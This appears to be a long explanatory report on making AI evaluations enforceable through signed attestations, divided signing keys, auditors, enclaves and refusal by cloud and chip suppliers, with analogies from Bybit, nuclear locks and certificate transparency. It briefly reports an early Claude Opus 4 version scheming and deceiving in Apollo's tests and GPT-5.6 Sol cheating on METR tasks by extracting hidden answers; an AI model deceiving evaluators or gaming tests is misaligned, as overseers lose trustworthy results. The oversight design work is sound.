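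The evaluators then write a statement that contains the model's fingerprint, the test they ran, the result and an expiry date. They sign it with a secret key. Anyone who has the matching public key can check that the evaluators signed this exact statement, and changing one character makes the signature invalid. The statement should also include a fingerprint of the test, because otherwise somebody could make the test easier without changing its name.

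When somebody asks a serving machine to load the model, the machine should do the following:

1. Calculate the fingerprint of the file it has received, without relying on one that came with the request.
2. Compare this with the fingerprint in the attestation.
3. Verify the signature with the evaluators' public key.
4. Confirm that the attestation names the required test and a passing result.
5. Confirm that it has not expired and that the evaluators have not withdrawn it.

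The machine must fingerprint the same copy it will run. If it fingerprints the file on the disk and then reads the disk again to load the model, somebody could replace the file in between. It is safer to copy the file into protected memory first and fingerprint that copy.

An expiry date is useful because a passing result can become outdated even if the model stays the same, for example if people find new ways to get dangerous answers from it. As with withdrawn approvals, the machine has to check for expiry when it loads the model and repeat the check while the model is running.

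Some approvals should also work only once. If a manager approves a $10,000 payment to a supplier, a dishonest employee could present the same approval again the next day. The fingerprint matches and the signature is genuine, so the bank would pay twice. To prevent this, the approval can carry a single-use number, or nonce. This works only if the bank records each number it accepts and refuses any it sees again. If two requests arrive at the same instant, the bank might find the number unused for both, so it must record the number and make the payment as one indivisible step.

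A single-use approval would be a nuisance for ordinary serving, where thousands of machines must load the same model for months. It suits exceptions better, such as permission to run an unapproved model in a test environment for one afternoon.

### in-toto and SLSA

Software companies already use signed statements like these to protect the software supply chain, the steps that turn source code into a finished program. in-toto is a standard for recording and signing those steps. An in-toto statement names an item, gives its fingerprint, and contains a claim about it in a stated format.

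SLSA (Supply-chain Levels for Software Artifacts) sets levels of assurance for how a company builds software. According to SignPath's *SLSA Attestations*, Google introduced it in 2021 and the Open Source Security Foundation now maintains it. One SLSA document, called provenance, describes where, when and how a program was produced. Another, the verification summary, is an in-toto statement that a verifier has examined a program and found that it meets a certain level. Within Google, Binary Authorization for Borg similarly links a program to its build record.

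Most programs include components that other people wrote. Under SLSA, a verifier can match each component's fingerprint to a summary for that component, so a genuine approval for one version doesn't cover another. Version 1.1 of SLSA also recommended recording the fingerprint of the policy that the verifier applied, so a reader can tell whether two programs passed the same rules.

These standards save an AI developer from inventing its own format, but they don't supply the safety test. A SLSA summary can show that a company built a program in the approved way, but the program can still be dangerous. The developer would have to define a new kind of claim for evaluation results and require its use, since SLSA only recommends the summary format, even for software.

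### The same weights in a different system

In the invented case, the serving machine calculates the model's fingerprint and finds that it matches the attestation, so the weights are exactly those that the evaluators tested. But since the evaluation, the product team has written a new system prompt (the standing instructions that the model receives before each conversation), given the model a tool for running code, and loosened a safety filter that blocks dangerous answers. None of this changes the weights, so the machine loads the model.

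Changes outside a model's weights can greatly affect its performance. ARC-AGI-3 is a test in which AI models work out unfamiliar games. In September 2026, OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra scored 62.7% on it with one set of surrounding software and 99.9% with another that used features designed by OpenAI (The Next Web, *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model*). An evaluator who used only the first set would have badly underestimated what the model could do with the second.

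Whether a model is safe to release can also depend on its system prompt and on later training. In its 2025 system card for Claude Opus 4, Anthropic reported that early versions often followed harmful system prompts. One of them, told to act as a shopping assistant for illegal markets, looked for weapons-grade nuclear material. Anthropic found that it had accidentally left out the only fine-tuning data that contained harmful system prompts, though it didn't think this was the sole cause. After several changes to the fine-tuning, the model rarely behaved this way.

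Fine-tuning usually changes the weights, so the fingerprint no longer matches. But a developer can instead store the changes in an adapter, a small file that the machine combines with the original weights when it loads them. The original file's fingerprint stays the same, so checking only that file won't detect the change.

The developer can tie the approval to the exact system that was checked by listing everything that shapes the model's behaviour, including the weights, adapters, system prompt, tools and filters. It fingerprints each item, then the whole list. The attestation includes the list's fingerprint, so if any item changes, the machines won't run the model.

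This rule is safe but very strict. If every edit to the system prompt needed another ten-day evaluation, the developer could make only about 36 edits a year, and staff would soon ask for exemptions. A more practical rule always requires a new attestation but varies the testing needed to get it.

| Change | Testing before a new attestation |
|---|---|
| Any fine-tuning, including an adapter | Full evaluation |
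| A tool that lets the model do something new | Repeat every test that the tool could affect |
| More computing time for each answer | Repeat the capability tests |
| A weaker safety filter | Repeat the misuse tests, unless the model passed them with no filter |
| A new system prompt | Short fixed test, then a full evaluation if the results get worse |
| A tool removed | None, if the evaluators agreed to this in advance |
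| Anything not on this list | Full evaluation |

The exception for filters suggests a way to reduce the work. If evaluators test the model with its filters off and its most powerful tools available, and it still can't do serious harm, their approval can also cover many less risky setups. This is also the only realistic approach when customers write their own system prompts, because an attestation can't list prompts that haven't been written yet.

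Small changes can add up. Suppose the short test allows a dangerous-capability score to rise by up to two points. If the developer compares each version only with the previous one, ten updates could raise the score by 20 points without a full evaluation. The developer should instead compare each version with the last one that had a full evaluation. The evaluators should also decide which row of the table a change belongs in, because the product manager has a reason to call every change small.

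There is no accepted standard for tying an approval to the exact thing that was checked. In *Frontier AI Auditing*, Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues (2026) recommend that a certificate name the model version, its safety configuration and how customers will access it, and that it lapse after any material change. They acknowledge that there is no agreement yet on which changes are material, and that AI systems change more often than products in most regulated industries.

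### Evaluators who tested an earlier version

Outside evaluators often test a model in the weeks before its launch, when the developer may still be changing it. Apollo Research, which tests AI models for deception, found that an early version of Claude Opus 4 schemed and deceived so often that Apollo advised Anthropic not to deploy that version, even inside the company. Anthropic thought the main reason was the version's willingness to follow harmful system prompts, and then worked to correct that.

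When Anthropic published the system card, it had no results from Apollo's tests on the final model. The outside evidence was about a model that Anthropic didn't release. Anthropic had run similar scenarios itself, and believed from them that the final model behaved roughly like other models already in use. This may well be true, but the evidence for it came from Anthropic. Apollo's warning was still useful because it came early enough for Anthropic to act on it.

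*Pre-Deployment Safety Testing Timelines for Frontier AI Models*, compiled by miclchen, lists other cases. Claude Opus 4.6 did the research and miclchen spot-checked it, so anyone relying on the details should confirm them. METR had seven days to test an earlier version of GPT-4.5, which OpenAI released in February 2025. The UK AI Security Institute received an early version of Claude Sonnet 4.5 seven days before the model's launch in September 2025. In April 2026, SecureBio, which tests models for biological risks, spent eight days testing two pre-release versions of GPT-5.5.

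Outsiders can find it hard to tell how much such differences matter. One SecureBio report calls the model it tested "Pre-Release Checkpoint 2", which could be identical to the released model or very different from it. A published fingerprint would show whether the weights are the same, as long as someone independent could compare it with the copy customers use.

Evaluators sometimes get the final version of a model. For its June 2026 report on GPT-5.6 Sol, METR (2026) received the final version from OpenAI, along with one that had its guardrails removed. Testing an earlier version leaves time to correct what the evaluators find. To get that time and still have the final version tested, a developer can invite evaluators early, fix the problems, freeze the model and repeat the important tests. The evaluators should sign an attestation only for the frozen version.

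### The Bybit theft

A signature also gives little protection if the signer is mistaken about what they are signing. On 21 February 2025, thieves took more than $1.4 billion from Bybit, a cryptocurrency exchange. *In-Depth Technical Analysis of the Bybit Hack* (Rivas, Santos and Sanz, 2025) calls it the largest cryptocurrency theft on record. The money was in a wallet that required approval from at least three authorised people (threshold approval). The thieves got those approvals without stealing anyone's key.

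Bybit's signers approved transfers on a website run by a company called Safe. The attackers had broken into a Safe developer's computer and altered the website's code in a way that affected only Bybit. When a Bybit signer approved a transfer, the altered code substituted another transaction just before the signer's wallet signed it. It then restored the original details, so the next signer would also see a normal transfer.

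The substituted transaction changed the wallet's record of which program controlled it. The wallet checked that the signatures matched the transaction, then carried it out. From then on it ran the attackers' program, which let them empty it. The altered code disappeared from Safe's website two minutes after the attack, according to *Bybit $1.4 Billion Breach Linked to Safe Wallet Vulnerability, Investigation Finds* (Sikder, 2025).

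Rivas and colleagues inferred from the code that the website probably showed the signers the intended transfer. The signers' wallets would have received the details of the substituted transaction, but in a form that people can't easily read. An expert on the theft told Communications of the ACM that the signers had approved the transaction without verifying its full details on the hardware device that held their keys. It would be unfair to blame carelessness alone, because the most suspicious detail was an unusual type of operation that Bybit had also used for a legitimate transfer in January.

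Safe later made its server reject any transaction whose details don't match the signature. This would have blocked the attack as the thieves carried it out, because they had attached a signature for one transaction to the details of another. But the thieves controlled the website's code, so they could have submitted matching details and falsified the display instead.

Other remedies don't depend on the website. Rivas and colleagues suggested a simpler wallet that could only make ordinary transfers. Signers could then have read what they were approving, and the attackers' operation would have been impossible. They also suggested a separate service that compares each transaction with fixed rules. A fourth signer would have helped much less, because that person would probably have used the same website.

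AI evaluators could make a similar mistake by signing a fingerprint they took from the developer's web page. They should calculate the fingerprint themselves from the copy they tested.

### The execution grant proposal

AI agents increasingly propose payments, software changes and other actions that are hard to undo. In *From Intent to Execution Grant* (September 2026), Wu, Zhang and colleagues proposed a standard for approving such actions one at a time. They work for Havenlon, a security company in Chengdu.

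Suppose a user asks an agent to pay Alice's invoice. The system first records the user's instruction in a structured form. The agent must then propose one complete action that specifies the exact account, amount and recipient. A decision program checks that the action fits the instruction and satisfies two sets of rules. One set is fixed. The other is for day-to-day operations and can add restrictions but can't remove any. The program also checks that all required evidence, such as a manager's approval, is present and still valid.

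If every check passes, the program produces a signed record that ties the decision to the action, the instruction, both sets of rules, the evidence, the circumstances and a time limit. This record does not allow the agent to act. A separate step issues an execution grant, which permits that action once. When the agent uses the grant, the system checks everything again and refuses if anything relevant has changed, for example if someone has replaced Alice with Bob.

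The system must make this last check, mark the grant as used and carry out the action in one indivisible step. Wu and colleagues tested this in 100 trials, each with 32 simultaneous requests to use the same grant, and exactly one request succeeded each time. In another 100 trials, one request tried to use a grant while another tried to cancel it, and no action went ahead after a cancellation. These were small tests of the company's own program, which handled only simulated financial transfers.

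Any change to either set of rules cancels every unused grant, even if the new rules would allow the same action. This makes sense for a payment that will go through within seconds, but it would be awkward for an AI model that stays in service for months, because a minor rule change could stop the service.

Wu and colleagues acknowledge that their standard doesn't ensure that every route to the action requires a grant, that the evidence is true, or that the recorded instruction is what the user meant. It also assumes that the payment software will do exactly what the grant permits. The Bybit theft shows why the recorded instruction matters. If Bybit had recorded "transfer funds to our other wallet" through an independent system, the substituted transaction would not have matched it. But if the instruction had also come through Safe's website, the thieves could have changed both the instruction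 and the transaction, and the grant would have authorised the theft.

### Convincing someone who may not see the model

A regulator or a rival company may want evidence that a developer has tested its model, but the developer won't want to hand over weights that were expensive to produce. The developer could instead provide the evidence through a trusted auditor, a secure hardware enclave or a zero-knowledge proof.

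A trusted auditor sees confidential information and tells others what it found. The main advantage is that the auditor can use judgement. When METR tested GPT-5.6 Sol, it wanted to estimate the length of task the model could complete with a 50% success rate, measured by how long a skilled person would need. The model often cheated, for example by extracting the hidden answer. The estimate was about 11 hours if METR counted cheating as failure, and over 270 hours if it counted cheating as success. METR concluded that neither figure was reliable, whereas a system that only proved that the test had run would have certified one of them.

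The audience still has to trust both the auditor and the auditor's access. METR used the model over an internet connection, so it could query the model but not fingerprint the weights. It therefore presumably had to take OpenAI's word that the model was the final version. METR had also signed a confidentiality agreement, and OpenAI had to approve its report. METR said it changed no conclusions as a result, but OpenAI had the legal right to block any conclusion that relied on confidential information. METR warned readers not to treat the evaluation as robust formal oversight.

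Brundage and colleagues define four levels of assurance for AI audits and consider the top two technically and organisationally infeasible for now. At the highest level, auditors could rule out serious deception by the company.

A secure hardware enclave is a protected part of a computer that keeps the computer's owner from reading or altering what happens inside. The developer and the evaluator first inspect the test program, then the developer supplies the model and the evaluator supplies the questions. Both learn the result without seeing each other's material. The program can fingerprint the model, and the hardware can sign the fingerprint and the result together, which links the result to the exact weights tested.

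The audience has to trust the chip's manufacturer and the program. The UN Scientific Advisory Board's *Verification of Frontier AI* warns that this kind of hardware is unlikely to withstand every attack by a state. It reports that experts disagree widely about whether hardware could provide verification that rival states would accept. The most optimistic expect production at scale to take two years and tens of millions of dollars, while others think it's impossible. Practical experience is also limited. Anthropic and the UK AI Security Institute have tried evaluations in enclaves on Nvidia's H100 chips, but Brundage and colleagues report that these trials covered only small systems not in commercial use.

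A zero-knowledge proof shows mathematically that a statement is true without revealing the information behind it. The developer publishes a commitment to the weights, which works like a fingerprint, and runs the test. The developer then produces a proof that the answers came from a model matching that commitment. Anyone can verify the proof without seeing the weights or trusting an auditor or chip manufacturer.

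Proving a calculation takes far more computing than doing it. If the proof needed 1,000 times as much, a ten-day calculation would take about 27 years to prove on the same machines. These proofs are therefore much easier to apply to a small model answering a few questions than to a frontier model using tools for days. They also don't hide the test questions from the developer, who has to run them. A developer that knows the questions in advance can train the model to pass, so the evaluators should choose them only after the developer has published its commitment.

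For a large model today, the most practical choice is probably an auditor with better access than METR had. The auditor can design the test, notice cheating and fingerprint the weights on the developer's premises, so the weights never have to leave. An enclave could later reduce how much the auditor has to see. With any of these methods, the regulator also needs to know which model customers are using. The serving machines would have to report the fingerprint of whatever they load, in a way the developer can't falsify.

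## Dividing control so that no one person can waive the check

A developer that owns its serving machines can falsify their reports or remove the attestation requirement. To protect the check from the chief executive, and from any engineer who can edit the loading software on their own, the developer has to require several people to agree to any change to the check, including some who don't answer to the chief executive.

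### What to divide

The invented developer has at least five powers that would let one person waive the evaluation.

| Power | What one person could do with it | Safer arrangement |
|---|---|---|
| Policy | Cut the required evaluation from ten days to an hour | The evaluators and a board committee both approve changes |
| Signing keys | Sign an attestation for an untested model | Several people each hold part of the key |
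| Software updates | Install loading software that ignores attestations | The machines accept only updates that several people have signed |
| Administrator accounts | Create an account with all the other powers | Two people approve each use |
| Logs | Delete the evidence | A separate team keeps its own copy |

All five kinds of control need dividing. If five people must sign each attestation but one administrator can replace the loading software, that administrator can still waive the check.

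Separation of duties means dividing a job among people so that nobody can finish it alone. For example, a clerk who orders supplies shouldn't also approve the invoices, or the clerk could pay a company that doesn't exist. The Center for Threat-Informed Defense's *NIST 800-53 AC-5* includes NIST's guidance that staff who manage access to a system should not also manage its audits. Otherwise an administrator could give herself access and then erase the record of it. Separation of duties doesn't help if the two people collude.

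Threshold approval makes an action impossible until at least k of n key holders approve it. Saltzer and Schroeder recommended the two-key version in a passage quoted in Shostack + Friends Blog's *Star Wars and Separation of Privilege* (2005). Once different people hold the two keys, no single accident, deception or breach of trust is enough to open the lock. NIST's catalogue includes two-person approval for system changes and, according to Tenable's *DUAL AUTHORIZATION*, for moving or deleting audit logs. A co-signer who cannot read a software update adds very little, and *CM-5 Access Restrictions for Change* specifies that both people need the skill to judge whether the change is correct.

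### Splitting the key itself

If a release tool counts approvals in a database, whoever runs the database can bypass a "three of five must approve" rule by adding the missing approvals. Splitting the signing key cryptographically can make the rule much harder to break.

A standard method, which the cryptographer Adi Shamir published in 1979, hides the key in a curve. Suppose the key is 7. The person setting up the system picks two more numbers at random, say 2 and 1, to define the curve y = 7 + 2x + x². The five holders receive its heights at x = 1, 2, 3, 4 and 5, which are 10, 15, 22, 31 and 42. Any three of these points determine the curve, so three holders can work out its height at x = 0, which is the key. Two holders can't, because for every possible key, some curve of this kind passes through both their points. Real systems use very large numbers and a form of arithmetic in which two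 points reveal nothing about the key.

However, whoever combines the three shares learns the key and can use it alone afterwards. A threshold signature avoids this because nobody ever assembles the secret key. Each holder uses their share to calculate part of a signature, and any three parts combine into one ordinary signature, which the serving machines verify with a single public key. The holders can also create their shares jointly, so that the whole key never exists.

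If three of five holders must sign an attestation, two of them can't produce a valid one, even if the chief executive orders them to. But this doesn't ensure that a machine checks for an attestation. The developer should therefore require the same three-of-five signature for any change to the loading software, and use machines with a chip that blocks software without it from starting. The chief executive could still buy new machines, but that takes longer and is harder to hide.

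Thieves can also copy the shares. In 1855 a British railway company sent gold from London towards Paris in safes with two locks, and kept the keys in London and Folkestone so that nobody could open the safes on the train. *Two-Person Control* (Pedersen, 2017), a history for the US nuclear weapons laboratory Sandia, describes how the thieves made wax impressions of both keys. They got one key with help from a railway employee and the other from an unlocked cupboard.

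### Choosing the holders

Suppose five people hold shares and any three can waive the ten-day evaluation. Before an important launch, each has a 20% chance of giving way to pressure. If they decide independently, the chance that at least three give way is

10 × 0.2³ × 0.8² + 5 × 0.2⁴ × 0.8 + 0.2⁵ ≈ 5.8%

The 10 is the number of ways to choose three people out of five, and the 5 is the number of ways to choose four. A single holder would waive the check 20% of the time.

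Enough holders also have to be available when there is a good reason to approve something. If each of the five is independently available 90% of the time, at least three are available about 99.1% of the time. Three-of-five approval is therefore both harder to get through pressure and easier to get for a good reason than approval from one person, though other thresholds may not have both advantages.

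| Approvals needed | Chance that pressure succeeds | Chance that enough holders are available |
|---|---|---|
| 1 of 1 | 20% | 90% |
| 2 of 5 | 26.3% | 99.95% |
| 3 of 5 | 5.8% | 99.1% |
| 4 of 5 | 0.7% | 91.9% |
| 5 of 5 | 0.03% | 59.0% |

The product manager can get a waiver more easily under a two-of-five rule than from a single holder, because there are five people to try and only two need to agree. Even under a three-of-five rule, there is about a 45% chance that the holders will waive the check at least once in ten launches under this much pressure.

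These figures depend heavily on the holders deciding independently. Suppose all five follow the orders of one chief executive, who has a 20% chance of deciding to skip the evaluation. The chance of a waiver is then 20%, the same as with a single holder. Replacing two of the five with outsiders doesn't help, because the three insiders can still waive the check without them. With two insiders and three independent outsiders, each outsider also having a 20% chance of voting to skip, the chance falls to about 10.4%. No employer should therefore control enough holders to reach the threshold.

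Holders with different employers may still be subject to the same pressure or deception. Three outside evaluators might all depend on the developer for their next contract, or all read the same falsified web page, as Bybit's signers probably did.

Pedersen describes two robberies in which criminals put pressure on both holders at once. In 1983 robbers at the Brink's-Mat warehouse near Heathrow threatened the only two guards who could open the vault, each of whom knew part of the combination. An employee had told the robbers who the two guards were. In Northern Ireland in 2004, a gang held relatives of two Northern Bank officials until the officials let the gang into the vault.

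Casinos choose their observers more carefully. People from unrelated parts of the organisation watch staff count the money, and one observer is often from the state's gaming commission. That official doesn't work for the casino's manager and has less to lose by refusing to sign a false count.

### The locks on US nuclear weapons

A permissive action link is a lock that keeps a nuclear weapon from working until somebody enters a code. In June 1962 President Kennedy decided to put these locks on all US nuclear weapons assigned to NATO commands, including those held by US forces. The White House's *Permissive Links for Nuclear Weapons in NATO* (1962) contains the order and a memo in which Kennedy's science adviser, Jerome Wiesner, listed four possible aims: stopping a single deranged person, keeping legal and political control American, preventing unauthorised use by troops in a crisis, and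 making a stolen weapon useless.

Some of these locks had a two-person rule built in. According to Pedersen, when a team changed the code, one person set half of it and another set the other half, so neither had to know the whole code.

Wiesner also pointed out that the code could stay at a distant headquarters or go to the US officer guarding the weapon. If the officer had it, the weapon would be as ready to fire as it was without the lock. Whether the lock gave headquarters control therefore depended on who held the code.

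Kennedy's order did not cover Minuteman missiles, which were based in the United States. The US Department of Defense put off a decision on those until it had a feasibility report, according to its *Permissive link for Minuteman* (1963). Bruce Blair, a former Minuteman launch officer, later claimed in *Keeping Presidents in the Nuclear Dark* (2004) that the missiles did get locks but that Strategic Air Command (SAC), which operated them, set every code to zeros. He said launch crews had instructions to check that nobody had accidentally dialled any other digit. He thought SAC worried much less about an unauthorised launch than about the locks interfering with a wartime order. Robert McNamara, defence secretary in the 1960s, believed he had made sure the missiles were locked and was outraged when Blair told him.

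The military told Congress that nobody had ever used a code of eight zeros to enable a Minuteman missile, according to Nextgov's *Pentagon Insists Nuclear Missile Launch Code Was Never '00000000'* (2014). Blair (2015) replied with evidence from the launch manuals. A 1973 manual listed eight zeros as the normal setting of the code switches, and the launch checklist had no step for entering anything else. By March 1978 the checklist had such a step. Blair also quoted the Strategic Air Command's official history for 1977, which described removing the enabling code from the launch centres so that crews would have to receive it with a launch order.

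The 1973 setting alone proves little, since zeros could have been a resting position. The missing step is harder to explain if crews needed a secret code from their superiors. If Blair quoted SAC's history accurately, the code was inside the launch centres until 1977, so crews already had everything they needed to launch, whatever the digits were.

The evidence about motive is weaker and comes mostly from Blair. An online post, *The secret code is 00000000*, argues that the locks were meant to protect weapons from capture, not from US launch officers, and that the Pentagon greatly feared a lock failing in wartime. This would help explain the choice of zeros, but a code every crew knew would also have given little protection against someone who captured a launch centre.

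Blair attributes the 1977 change mainly to staffing. SAC wanted to save money by having fewer launch officers. Those who remained would be on duty more often, so SAC decided to let one of the two officers in each crew sleep during a shift. This conflicted with the rule that two people must watch each other near nuclear weapons, though Blair reports that crews had already been sleeping on duty. The change replaced that rule with a code from headquarters, and without the code neither one officer nor both together could launch.

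Control was still undivided at the top. *Q&A* (Jacobson, 2018), an interview with Blair, reported that no Cabinet member could curb the president's authority to order a nuclear strike.

### A second key at an AI developer

Some AI developers already divide control over model weights. In 2024 OpenAI said it required several people to approve access to its weights, and in 2025 Anthropic announced two-person authorisation as part of its stricter security measures. Google's Binary Authorization for Borg similarly involves a second engineer. These measures make it harder for a thief or a careless employee to act alone. But the approvers work for the same company, so the measures offer much less protection against its chief executive.

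Other arrangements give power to people further from the launch schedule. OpenAI set up a board committee in 2024 that can delay a release over safety concerns. Anthropic has a trust whose members own no shares in the company and can elect a majority of its board. These people could hold keys, so that a launch would wait until enough of them approved instead of going ahead unless they objected in time.

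For releases, the invented developer could give shares to its head of safety, a board member, an outside evaluator, a government testing institute and an insurer. The insurer is useful because it would lose money if a dangerous model were released. Only two of the five are insiders, so they can't reach the threshold of three on their own.

Thousands of machines load the weights in normal operation, so the holders could not approve each load. They could instead protect the weights by approving the loading software and the list of machines, and by separately approving any request to copy the weights elsewhere.

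For large training runs, the software that assigns work to the machines could refuse any run above a certain size without the holders' approval. There is no finished model to evaluate at that stage, so the holders would have to approve a plan for testing and security, then approve again at set points before the run continued. If the developer rents the machines, their owner could hold a share. Chips that need a licence to keep running could also give outsiders a say.

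Developers may object that outsiders will leak secrets. An outside holder doesn't need the model's weights, and one share reveals nothing about the key. But the holder does need to see the evaluation results, because a fingerprint alone doesn't show whether the evaluation was any good. Those results might include ways to get dangerous answers from the model. Letting holders read them only on the developer's premises would reduce the risk of a leak but not remove it.

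Another objection is delay, which costs the invented developer $3 million a day. The holders can avoid much of the delay by following the ten-day evaluation as it happens instead of starting to read when it ends. NIST's guidance in myctrl.tools' *AC-3(2) Dual Authorization* says organisations should consider the risk of requiring two-person approval when public safety depends on an immediate response. The developer could therefore require three holders' approval to start serving a model but let any one holder stop it. To prevent abuse, the stop could end after a day unless two more holders confirmed it.

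The developer might also win over an outside holder with money, future contracts or a job. In the three-of-five example, one holder who always agrees to a waiver raises the chance that pressure succeeds from 5.8% to about 18%, which is nearly as bad as having a single holder. A holder who always refuses does less damage, since the other four can still provide three approvals about 95% of the time. NIST suggests rotating the people who give approval to make collusion harder. It would also help if the developer couldn't choose, pay or dismiss the outside holders. A levy on all developers could cover their fees instead. A government holder could have political reasons to approve a dangerous model or block a safe one, but with one share of five it couldn't do either alone.

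## Making the next organisation refuse

Dividing the keys protects the check on the developer's own machines, but the chief executive could still buy or rent other machines where nobody else holds a key. That becomes much harder if the companies supplying those machines demand proof of the evaluation first.

Mortgage lenders already do something like this. A lender usually won't release the money for a house until the buyer has insured the building. Even buyers in a hurry can't skip the insurance, because they need the money, so no inspector has to visit them to check.

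### When a refusal holds

The mortgage arrangement works partly because the lender can verify that a house is insured by reading a certificate, which takes a minute. If the lender had to assess each house for fire risk itself, it might do it badly or not at all.

The lender can also lose money by accepting false proof of insurance. If an uninsured house burns down, the buyer may stop paying, and the lender has only a burnt plot to sell. The buyer also can't easily switch to a laxer lender, since nearly all lenders require the same proof. Nasdaq's stricter rule for brokers was weak here, because customers could have sent their orders to another exchange.

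Suppose the invented developer pays $40 million a month to run its model on computers in a cloud provider's data centres. The provider can verify the evaluators' signature in a fraction of a second, but it loses nothing if the model turns out to be dangerous, unless a law or contract makes it pay. Refusing to serve the model for ten days costs the provider about $13 million if the developer waits, and $480 million a year if the developer moves to a rival. The provider therefore faces the same kind of competitive pressure as the developer, and may well give way too. If every large provider had to refuse, the developer would gain little by threatening to leave.

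### Certificates that browsers reject

When a browser connects to a bank's website, the site presents a certificate, a signed statement that a particular key belongs to that site. Companies called certificate authorities sign these statements. Browsers used to accept a certificate for any site from any authority on their list, so one careless authority could endanger the users of any site. In 2011 an intruder at DigiNotar, a Dutch authority, issued more than 500 false certificates. One of them was for Google, and somebody used it to intercept traffic from about 300,000 internet addresses, nearly all in Iran. Google had no way of knowing the certificate existed.

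Certificate Transparency makes secret certificates useless. It works like this:

1. The authority submits each new certificate to several public logs. The design of a log makes it obvious if the operator later deletes or alters an entry.
2. Each log returns a signed promise to publish the certificate, usually within a day.
3. The authority or the website supplies these promises along with the certificate.
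4. The browser verifies the promises with the logs' public keys and blocks the page if there are too few.

Chrome has required this for new certificates since April 2018, Safari since October 2018 and Firefox since 2025. The warning may be only a soft stop for users, who can sometimes click past it, but it is close to a hard stop for the website, since a shop can't survive on only the customers who ignore a full-page security warning. The arrangement meets all the conditions for a refusal that holds, because verifying a signature takes almost no computing power, a browser company loses users if attackers can spy on them, and a website can't choose which browser its visitors use.

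The logs have also exposed bad authorities. In 2015 Google learned from them that Symantec, one of the largest authorities, had issued certificates for Google's site without permission. Symantec reported 23 improper test certificates. Google searched the logs for a few minutes and found more, and Symantec then reported another 164 for existing websites and 2,458 for unregistered web addresses. After outsiders found further problems in 2017, Google phased out Chrome's acceptance of Symantec's certificates, and Symantec sold its certificate business.

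A browser verifies only that a certificate is public, so a false one can still pass. The site's owner has to watch the logs and complain. A public log of AI evaluations would have the same limit. The machines that serve a model could refuse any attestation missing from the log, which would stop a developer from relying on a secret one, but somebody would still have to read the entries to notice a poor evaluation.

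### Containers without a weight

Crews put heavy containers at the bottom of a stack, so a wrongly declared weight can make the stack collapse. After the container ship *MSC Napoli* failed structurally in the English Channel in 2007, UK investigators weighed about 660 containers from its deck. They found that 137 differed from their declared weight by more than three tonnes. Shippers already had a duty to declare weights accurately, but a wrong declaration did not stop a container from being shipped.

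Since 1 July 2016, an international safety convention has barred ships and terminals from loading a packed container without a verified weight. The shipper can weigh the full container, or weigh the contents and add the weight of the empty box. The terminal's computer only has to check that the figure is there, and the terminal has a reason to enforce the rule because it has its own cranes and workers to protect. Nearly all merchant ships are registered in countries that have joined the convention, so a shipper can't easily find a lawful alternative.

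The queues and chaos that exporters had predicted mostly didn't happen. It is less clear how much more accurate the weights became, because good before-and-after figures are scarce. A shipper can still submit a guess, and a computer that checks only whether a number was entered will accept it. Terminals that weigh containers themselves, for example with sensors on their cranes, don't have this problem. An AI company that asks only whether a supplier's model has an evaluation certificate could similarly accept many models that have barely been evaluated.

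### Smart contracts

A smart contract is a program on a blockchain, a record that many computers keep jointly. It might hold a buyer's money and pay the seller only after a courier signs for the delivery. Each computer that verifies the record runs the program itself and rejects any payment that breaks the conditions. The seller can't get paid through a computer with looser checks, because the money exists only in the shared record.

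The key that can replace the program is one weak point, and thieves exploited it in Bybit's smart-contract wallet. Removing the power to make changes is also risky. In November 2017 a user accidentally disabled shared code that hundreds of Parity wallets relied on. Those wallets held more than 500,000 ether, then worth about $150 million, and their owners could no longer move it.

Outside data is the other weak point. A smart contract can't observe a delivery or a market price, so it has to use what somebody reports. In October 2022 a trader drove up the price of a token on Mango Markets, a lending and trading service. The service's software followed its rules, accepting the inflated price and letting him borrow about $110 million against his holdings. Similarly, a smart contract could hold back a developer's payment until a model passes its evaluation, but it would depend entirely on whoever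 reports the result.

### Who could refuse an AI developer

Cloud providers are the most obvious candidates. The UN Scientific Advisory Board describes a system in which a developer notifies a government or international body before training a highly capable model, and the cloud provider verifies the notification before granting access to large numbers of machines. The board considers this technically feasible. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (Ansari, 2026) rates 20 ways of controlling AI through computing hardware and puts refusal by cloud providers among those ready to use now.

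A provider still has to know which customers need the proof, and a customer training AI could claim to be modelling the climate. Ansari reports that software has recognised AI training with 95% accuracy from signs such as power use, but nobody has systematically tested it against customers who try to disguise their work. A customer can also split a job between providers. Some leading developers, including Google and Meta, run their own data centres, so the organisation that would have to refuse them is whoever sells them chips.

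App stores could reject any phone app whose model lacks an attestation. Apple and Google control most phone software, but customers could still reach the model through a web browser. Google also sells its own AI models, so it would be judging its competitors. Insurers could refuse to cover an unevaluated model, but a rich developer might do without insurance unless its customers or the law required it.

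In November 2026 the US Commerce Department made chip suppliers responsible for this kind of refusal, though for export control rather than safety testing. A supplier needs a licence if it knows that a data centre will give a company from China, or another restricted country, more than a set amount of computing power. The threshold is equivalent to about 750 Nvidia H100 chips, according to The Vanguard USA's *BIS Rule Targets Remote Access to US AI Chips Abroad* (2026). If the data centre won't disclose enough about its customers, the supplier must resolve the doubt before proceeding, according to National Law Review's *BIS Targets Remote Access to Advanced Computing* (2026). Katten's *Commerce Department Releases New Export Rules For Advanced AI Chips* (2026) goes further, warning that the government will presume suppliers knew of a prohibited use.

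That presumption gives the supplier something to lose, and it can no longer benefit from not asking. But a customer could rent 700 chips from each of ten data centres and stay under the threshold at each. If the customer used them all for one training run, the sites would probably count as linked, though each supplier might not know about the others. The rule may also face a legal challenge. WilmerHale's *US Government Restricts Remote Access To Advanced AI Chips* (2026) points out that the department had advised that renting out computing power fell outside its export rules, and had backed a bill to extend its authority.

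### Chips that need a licence

A chip could itself refuse to work without permission, even in a data centre that the developer owns. With offline licensing, the chip gets a limited budget of calculations and needs outside approval for more. *Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* (2025) compares this to a pause button that governments could use after the chips have been sold. The steps would be roughly these:

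1. The manufacturer builds in a counter and the licensing authority's public key.
2. The chip produces a nonce, or single-use number, and its owner sends this to the authority with a request for a licence.
3. The authority signs a licence that contains the nonce, a budget of calculations and an expiry date.
4. The chip verifies the signature, which doesn't require an internet connection, and subtracts each calculation from the budget.
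5. When the budget or the time runs out, the chip stops or slows down. In one design that Ansari describes, it drops to 1% of its normal speed.

The authority could demand a passing evaluation before each renewal. Suppose a chip performs 10¹⁵ calculations a second and its licence covers ten days at full speed. With 10,000 such chips, a developer could perform about 8.6 × 10²⁴ calculations before it had to renew the licences. That is just under 10²⁵, the amount of training computation above which EU law presumes that a model has high-impact capabilities. With 20,000 chips, the developer would pass that amount in less than six days, without renewing any licence. The authority therefore has to know how many chips each developer has, as well as limiting each chip.

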